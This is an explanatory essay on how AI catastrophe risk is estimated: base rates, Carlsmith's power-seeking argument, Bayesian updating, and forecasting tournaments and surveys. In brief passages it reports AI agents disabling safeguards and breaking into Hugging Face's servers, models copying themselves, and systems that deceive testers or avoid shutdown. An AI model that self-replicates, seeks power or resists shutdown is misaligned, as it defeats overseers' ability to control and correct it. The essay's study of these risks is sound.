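A base rate is the share of past cases in which something happened, and the set of cases is the reference class. For an event that has never happened the share is zero, which is a poor forecast, since every kind of disaster was once unprecedented. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula that avoids the zero, now known as the rule of succession. If an event happened in $s$ of the past $n$ years, its probability next year is

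$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose someone counts three years of capable AI agents without a catastrophe. The rule gives $(0+1)/(3+2)$, or 1 in 5, for the fourth year.

Laplace assumed that every year has the same unknown chance $p$, and that before any evidence comes in, all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. Those values average one half, so the rule starts at 1 in 2. Each quiet year makes the high values less plausible and lowers the average, first to 1 in 3, then 1 in 4, then 1 in 5. After $n$ quiet years it is

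$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The 1 in 5 therefore comes mostly from the starting assumption and very little from the three years. It would take 98 years without the event to lower the estimate to 1%, and 9,998 to lower it to 1 in 10,000. A short record without the event can't show that the risk is small, and the 1 in 5 isn't evidence that it is large. Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understood the solar system should be far more confident than the rule implies.

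The choice of reference class matters even more. Counting from 1956, the year of the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, gives 70 years without an AI catastrophe and a chance of 1 in 72. Someone who asks about human extinction from any cause can count the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, which gives about 1 in 300,000. The formula is the same each time and doesn't show which record to use. It also assumes the risk stays constant, but the AI systems of 2026 are very different from those of 2023.

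Researchers sometimes extrapolate from small events to large ones instead. As Beard and colleagues recount, they have done this for solar flares and for deaths from biological attacks, by assuming that sizes follow a power law. If $x_0$ is the size of the smallest event counted, the share of events that reach size $x$ is

$$\left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly large events become rare. Take AI accidents that kill at least 50 people, and ask what share of them would kill 800 million, which is 16 million times as many. If $\alpha$ is 1, the answer is 1 in 16 million. If $\alpha$ is one half, it is 1 in 4,000. AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to estimate $\alpha$, a problem that the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, also raises. Any trend in those deaths would probably imply a tiny risk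 of extinction, titotal adds, but it would describe current technology and not the future systems that people worry about.

The historical record can also mislead because only survivors can read it. Even if extinction had been very likely, they would find no extinction in their past. This problem is smaller for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, because the survivors would remember it. Gordon Woo, whose work Beard and colleagues cite, argues for adding near misses to the record, since very rare events seldom appear in it. The attack on Hugging Face could count as a near miss, but someone would have to judge how close it came to something much worse, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too.

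### Multiplying premises

Breaking the event into steps can make it easier to judge. If a disaster requires $A$, $B$ and $C$, its probability is

$$P(A,B,C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A,B)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ means the probability of $B$ if $A$ is true. The same rule combines the six premises of the general argument for autonomous harm. For example, the chance that defenders fail has to be the chance that they fail against a system that can already pursue long plans and keep itself running.

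The best-known estimate of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. He asked whether, by 2070, AI systems would seek power that nobody meant them to have and so permanently disempower humanity. He considered systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.

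| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
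| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was quite unsure about the third premise. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a real system only has to behave in the situations it meets. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system was deceiving its testers. He had doubts about the fourth premise largely because he expected warnings to come first, and companies and governments might heed them. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the defeat of humanity.

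Small changes to the premises' probabilities compound. Raising each of the first five by a quarter of its value triples the result, to about 16%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates replaced the single numbers in a similar chain with ranges. His best estimate was 1.6%, and he concluded that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Carlsmith had also tried sampling from ranges, and warned that it misses some of the ways the premises depend on each other.

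In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI could not explain this by itself, because the product would be only 9.9% even if the first two premises were certain. He must also have become more worried about the later premises or about routes to catastrophe that the six leave out. In November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That claim has no 2070 deadline and doesn't mention the six premises, so it does not estimate quite the same thing as the earlier two figures.

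People can break a risk into the same steps and still reach very different estimates. Beard and colleagues describe a dispute over experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who had criticised such experiments, estimated the chance that one would start a pandemic, and so did Ron Fouchier, who had carried them out. Both sides multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

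### The dispute over long chains

Yudkowsky thinks multiplying stages is a bad way to reason, and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which multiply to about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two. Prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

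Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably went wrong by judging the later stages by the world of August 2015. In his view, Silver should have imagined a world in which Trump had already won repeatedly, and asked what those wins implied about Trump and the voters. Yudkowsky thinks this is hard even for people who know they should do it. He adds that people often overlook other routes to the same outcome, and that they avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives a stage more than a 90% chance will give any outcome with 20 stages at most a 12% chance, however likely it really is.

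A simple case shows how much the failure to imagine earlier successes can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that controlling AI is hard or easy. If it is hard, each of five premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over the two possibilities, every premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. The correct answer is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^5 + 0.5 \times 0.1^5 \approx 30\%$$

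Multiplying the probabilities of the premises as if they were independent gives a result that is too low by a factor of nearly ten, because the first premise, if true, is good evidence that control is hard.

The method also has defenders. Yudkowsky had singled out the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that he had left out other routes because they were much less likely. In the discussion that followed, one person recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the technique all the time. Another worried far more about people becoming overconfident because of an oversimplified story.

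A detailed scenario for an AI catastrophe can seem more likely than it is. Each step can seem natural given the one before, and it is easy to forget that ten steps with a 90% chance each will all happen only 35% of the time. Carlsmith had this worry about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". Listing many routes to disaster can also inflate the risk. If a writer names ten independent routes and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%, and people's reluctance to call any route very improbable pushes that total up.

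Carlsmith tested whether the number of premises had affected his answer by compressing them into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He admits this is weak reassurance, because he already knew the longer version's answer. A group of superforecasters who later reviewed his argument provided a better check. Multiplying their median probabilities for the six premises gives about 0.2%, but their median estimate for all six being true together was 1%. The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, though part of it may be an artefact, since a product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

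The equation is correct, so the dispute is about whether people can supply the right numbers for it. A chain is most trustworthy when it is short, every step is necessary, and the forecaster has also estimated the outcome directly and can explain any difference between the two estimates. Carlsmith's chain is also useful regardless of the probability it produces, because two people who disagree about that probability can find out which premise they disagree on.

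### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the soundness of the argument. The full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks that even then the disaster would have a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens. Adding the roughly one in a billion chance that the disaster happens even though the argument is sound brings the total to just over one in a million,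 about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

Probably more than one in a thousand papers have serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a mistake could kill.

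To estimate $P(A)$, the probability that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues separate the theory behind the argument, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. A calculation error caused the loss of a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model a 95% chance given that theory, and the calculation a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole argument has about a 94% chance of being sound. In arguments about AI, the model is usually the weakest part, since these arguments involve little arithmetic.

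Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in the report probably means it understates the risk, because almost any other figure is higher than one in a billion. Similarly, doubt lowers an estimate near certainty because almost any other figure is lower. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies a 99% chance of disaster if it is sound. A reader who thinks the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and that disaster would still have a 5% chance if it were, would put the total chance at about 80%. Doubt matters less in the middle of the scale, and it may hardly change an estimate like Carlsmith's 5%.

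The correction also applies to claims that something is impossible. RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that its researchers missed something important, and a 1 in 100 chance of extinction by that route if they did, the risk is 1 in 2,000. Both inputs are invented, which is the method's main weakness. The chance of disaster if an argument has an unknown flaw can't be taken from that argument, and there is usually no other source for it. In the one-in-a-billion example, that chance could be anything from almost zero to one, so the total risk could be anything from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The formula is more useful for showing that a tiny number deserves little trust than for producing a better estimate.

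A second, independent argument can help. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two analyses of AI risk do not reduce the chance of error this much if they share an assumption, such as that people would notice the preparations for an attack.

### Updating on incidents

Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

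$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{safe})}$$

Here a "dangerous" world is one in which AI will cause a catastrophe, and a "safe" world is one in which it won't. Someone who starts with a 1% probability that our world is dangerous has odds of 1 to 99. If an incident then happens that is three times as likely in dangerous worlds as in safe ones, the odds become 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

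The same calculation can be done with whole numbers. Imagine 10,000 possible worlds, 100 of them dangerous. An incident happens in 60% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the safe ones, which is 60 dangerous worlds and 1,980 safe ones. About 3% of the worlds with an incident are therefore dangerous, up from 1% of all worlds. The increase is modest because there are so many more safe worlds that most incidents happen in them.

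The factor of three is a judgement, because nobody can observe a collection of safe and dangerous worlds. The attack on Hugging Face shows why people choose different factors. Someone who thought safe AI systems would almost never break into a real company should use a large factor. But Karnofsky and his critics Narayanan and Kapoor all expected early warnings of this kind. If the attack was about as likely under either view, the factor is close to one and the attack should not change anyone's mind much.

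The factor also depends on how one describes the incident. "AI agents attacked a company" sounds much more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. A fuller description would add that safeguards were disabled, that the tasks were impossible and that the agents did not try to hide from people, all of which also fit a safe world with careless testing. It would also add that hundreds of agents joined a common effort nobody had ordered, which fits a dangerous world better. An incident can also lower the risk if it frightens companies into fixing the problem. Someone who thinks early warnings are twice as common in worlds that end well should lower a 1% estimate of catastrophe to about 0.5%.

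If three incidents were independent and each tripled the odds, together they would multiply the odds by 27 and raise a probability of 1% to about 21%. But the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in 2026 all involved cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards off. If one cause explains all three, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

Consistency is a partial check on people's choices. Anyone who would raise their estimate after an incident has to lower it after a period without one. With the figures above, 40% of dangerous worlds and 80% of safe ones have no incident in a year, so a quiet year should halve the odds of danger. Someone who counts incidents as evidence but not quiet years, or the reverse, is not following Bayes' rule.

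People who agree on how strongly the evidence points to danger will stay far apart if they started far apart. Evidence that is three times as likely in dangerous worlds as in safe ones moves one person from 30% to 56% and another from one in a million to three in a million. The second person would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely in dangerous worlds as in safe ones to reach 1%.

Some philosophers have tried to derive a starting probability of extinction from humanity's place in its own history. In one version of this "doomsday argument", people alive now should assume that they live at a random moment in the life of the species, which gives them a 2.5% chance of being in its last fortieth. If humans have existed for about 200,000 years, being in the last fortieth would mean that the species has at most about 5,100 years left, so the chance of extinction within that time is about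 2.5%. Another version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues give such arguments their lowest rating for rigour, but see some use for them as starting points, which matter a lot when evidence is scarce.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. A forecaster, it argues, can justify a probability to a sceptic using past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to calculate the effects of a large one. For extinction by AI, there are no suitable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters are left with judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting probabilities as "feelings dressed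 up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record can't be a reason to trust someone's probability for an event that has never happened. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each forecaster answers a different set of questions. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, each would have to make around 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Exaggerating small risks a hundredfold would therefore barely affect a forecaster's score.

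This result depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. With enough questions about rare events, researchers could therefore detect whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks. But they could not be sure that skill at judging other rare events, such as financial crashes, carries over to AI, so the objection about reference classes still applies.

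Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to raise their estimates, because the penalty for calling an event impossible and being wrong is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but they find them less persuasive and do not discuss them.

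They argued in 2024 that hardly any evidence could change people's minds about the risk, and noted that few participants had changed theirs in the largest forecasting tournament on the subject. The incidents of 2026 changed their own view of what agents can do in cyberattacks, which weakens this part of their case. Evidence can apparently change opinions about single premises, even if it has not brought estimates of the overall risk closer together.

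Some of the replies defend the use of probabilities in general. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding basic Bayesian reasoning. This largely misses their point, since they accept that a unique event can have a probability and object only to using these particular estimates in policy. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI's progress. Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, has a professional interest in the answer, but her point is sound for questions that are settled within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such forecasts are useful.

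Carlsmith defends his use of numbers on the grounds that words are vaguer. A phrase like "significant risk" could mean 1% to one reader and 30% to another, and the two might never discover that they disagree. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she put the chance of AI doom at 15% and regarded this as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times smaller. Because Khan gave a number, other people could see how far her idea of optimism was from theirs.

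*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes ways to make the forecasts better. One is to divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer. The teams would learn their scores within days, even on a question about 2050. Forecasters would also practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, and experts would name early signs of a distant risk that anyone can check within a few years. The paper calls predictions of other people's answers a silver standard, because two teams can predict each other perfectly and both be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor add that teams may copy the median from an earlier tournament, which would narrow the range of estimates without making them more accurate.

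Any estimate meant for policy also has to specify what people will do about the risk. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody deflects it, but a reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that AI has no such natural baseline. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. A single figure for the risk of extinction doesn't give a government the two probabilities it needs to decide whether to restrict AI, one with the restriction and one without it.

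Another reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, or that they would make matters worse, as they claim in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom, and that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

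## What experts, forecasters and the public estimate

The largest attempt to collect careful estimates of extinction risk is the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other existential risks, and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasting. The organisers wanted forecasts from both groups and wanted to see whether the groups could persuade each other. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most participants had not yet used a capable language model.

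### How the tournament worked

Clancy (2024) describes the tournament's procedure in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and could revise their numbers. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw what other groups had written and could revise once more. The participants debated 59 questions, many covering several dates, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

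Accurate forecasts about extinction are hard to reward because nobody can collect a prize if humanity dies out. A forecaster who cared only about prizes should therefore answer 0%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that most of the tournament's prize money was for other things, such as persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts of smaller events that might precede extinction. For distant dates, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, which removes the incentive to say 0%.

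### The estimates

The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Their largest disagreement, in percentage points, was about AI. The table shows the median estimates for extinction caused by AI, including those from a separate survey of the public.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
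| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Members of the public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, the year people usually quote, and 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. As a rough estimate, dividing the medians suggests they expected more than one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about one in 50 nuclear catastrophes. RAND's later finding on nuclear war is consistent with this.

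Estimates varied enormously within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts who answered gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. The confidence intervals around the medians are much narrower, but they show how much the median might change with another sample of similar people, not how far it might be from the true risk. For superforecasters' estimates of extinction from all causes, the top of the 95% interval was only twice the bottom.

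### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when no event would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the distant future.

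This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

Some participants gave more mundane explanations. They had to argue in written comments, and one recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Most of the dozen people on his team used anonymous usernames. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the superforecasters who stayed had fewer experts to argue with.

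The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates for every source of catastrophe and extinction. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Some evidence suggests that people who predict opinions well also predict events well over short periods. If that holds over decades, it is a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

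A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Most of those who stayed to the end were superforecasters, who mostly gave low estimates, so a participant with a low estimate could have guessed the others' estimates well without any special skill. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them had been discussing forecasts with each other for years. The two groups predicted the experts' estimates about equally well.

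### Who took part

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The organisers recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and they acknowledge that those who signed up are not representative of their fields.

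Going to a meetup doesn't make anyone's estimate wrong, and some people probably joined the movement because they had studied the arguments about AI and found them convincing. But people who learned the same arguments from each other may share the same mistakes, so 30 such experts provide less evidence than 30 who reached their views separately. The reading material may also have made the estimates more alike, because it listed seven earlier figures for the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%.

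Selection effects are even stronger in surveys of people who work on AI risk, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely choose such jobs. In a 2021 survey, 44 of these workers estimated the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The median estimate was 30%. That outcome is much broader than extinction.

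The superforecasters were selected too, for their accuracy on questions that mostly resolve within two years. Expecting little change is usually right over such short periods, but that habit would make their forecasts less accurate if AI were about to change the world quickly.

### The accuracy check of 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four questions.

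| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The same few years of progress in language models produced all four outcomes, so they are not four independent successes for the experts.

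The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts also expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall further than superforecasters did, but it stayed above both groups' forecasts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better results on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

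The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

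The superforecasters gave low extinction estimates partly because they expected AI to develop slowly, and the errors about AI weaken that reason. They gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while experts gave 9%. A survey after the tournament, which defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much as that would, gives some idea of how much this expectation mattered. The superforecasters who answered had put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and raised it to 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. AI experts raised their estimate from 2% to 6%.

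By their own estimates, superforecasters who were wrong about the speed of AI would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about four. But even assuming AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters'. Most of the disagreement must have been about what AI would do once it arrived, and scores on mathematics tests provide hardly any evidence about that. The wording also complicates the comparison, because the second question did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction.

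Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, not of catastrophe, but anyone who accepted the superforecasters' reasoning in 2022 and now expects AGI well before 2070 should raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.2% towards 1%.

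In the tournament, forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions gave about the same estimates of long-term risks as those who were less accurate; the correlation was close to zero. A record of short-range accuracy therefore doesn't show whose extinction estimates to trust.

### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, for eight weeks in April and May 2023, to find out why the two sides disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The institute summarised the study in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues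 published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

This time the participants talked on video calls as well as in writing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Poor communication therefore can't be the main reason people failed to agree in the tournament.

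The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below 1 million, or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment alone would not count, although it could under Bostrom's or Ord's definition. One reader of the study thought extinction was perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, so a broader definition could raise some people's estimates considerably.

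Sceptics and concerned participants both thought it likely (90% and 88% respectively) that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned participants expected AI to become far more capable than people much sooner, and thought it more likely to develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also had less faith in society's response and thought it would be easier for an advanced AI to kill everyone. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

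These differences came from the groups' starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The groups disagreed about which past cases to compare AI with, and discussion had done little to settle that disagreement in the earlier tournament.

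The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in people's well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned participants' 40%, whereas their estimates for 2100 had differed by a factor of more than 150. The question changed both the period and the harms, so it is hard to tell which change narrowed the gap between their estimates. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, which is about 19 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore have expected most of the harm to come later or to fall short of an existential catastrophe.

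Many sceptics were also more worried than their numbers suggest. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### The finding that could change minds

The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory had. Concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without such a finding.

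The organisers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That seems tiny, but it is an average over both possible answers, and one of them could still change a person's mind a good deal. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives some crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate will rise to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 0.41%. Weighted by their chances, the two results have to average out to the present estimate:

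$$0.2 \times 3.37\% + 0.8 \times 0.41\% \approx 1\%$$

A sceptic who thought their estimate of the risk was likely to rise a lot would already have a higher estimate, so it is difficult to find a single question that both sides expect to bring their estimates closer together. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who came up with 75.

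The evidence from 2026 does not meet the study's condition as worded, which requires in part that AI systems "successfully resist attempts to shut them down" outside a controlled environment. Models copied themselves in Palisade's experiments, but nobody tried to stop them. METR concluded in the spring that rogue deployments inside AI companies could not withstand a determined effort to end them. In July, OpenAI's agents operated outside a controlled environment, but they were not trying to survive, and Hugging Face locked them out within two days after they got into its servers.

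How far the evidence falls short depends on what counts as resisting shutdown. A reader of the study asked whether a system would meet the criterion by keeping paid-for copies of itself with several cloud providers, so that others could take over when someone deleted one, or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters and run there, which would be much harder. Agents already have many of the skills for the easier version, but no published test has shown one keeping itself running this way while people tried to remove it. Sceptics have therefore seen about half of the evidence they asked for, and still lack the half that matters most for whether people could regain control.

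### AI researchers and the public

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys many more people than the tournament did, but asks each for much less thought. In 2023, it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power within 100 years. Other versions of the question had medians of 5% or 10%. In its 2022 survey, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, was also 5%.

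These researchers are less closely tied to effective altruism than the tournament's experts, so their answers suggest that the experts' 3% was not simply a result of how they were recruited. But the two figures measure different things, because only the researchers' figure includes disempowerment. Only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022 responded, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

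Pollsters mostly ask the public to describe risks in words rather than give numbers. In a 2023 YouGov poll of Americans, 44% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race, while 70% thought so of nuclear war. In a Rethink Priorities survey the same year, 42% of people picked nuclear war from a list as the most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% picked AI. Two-thirds thought extinction by AI within ten years "not at all likely". People can find AI alarming when asked about it directly and still rank it well below other dangers. Their numerical estimates are even harder to interpret, because answers in the tournament's public survey changed enormously with the question's format.

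### How the average changes the answer

If five people put the risk of a catastrophe at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, their mean estimate is 2.2% (about 1 in 45) and their median is 0.1% (1 in 1,000). A newspaper could report either figure.

The person who said 10% accounts for 90% of the mean. If that person had said 20%, the mean would be 4.2% and the median would still be 0.1%. If the person with the lowest estimate had said one in a trillion, neither the mean nor the median would noticeably change.

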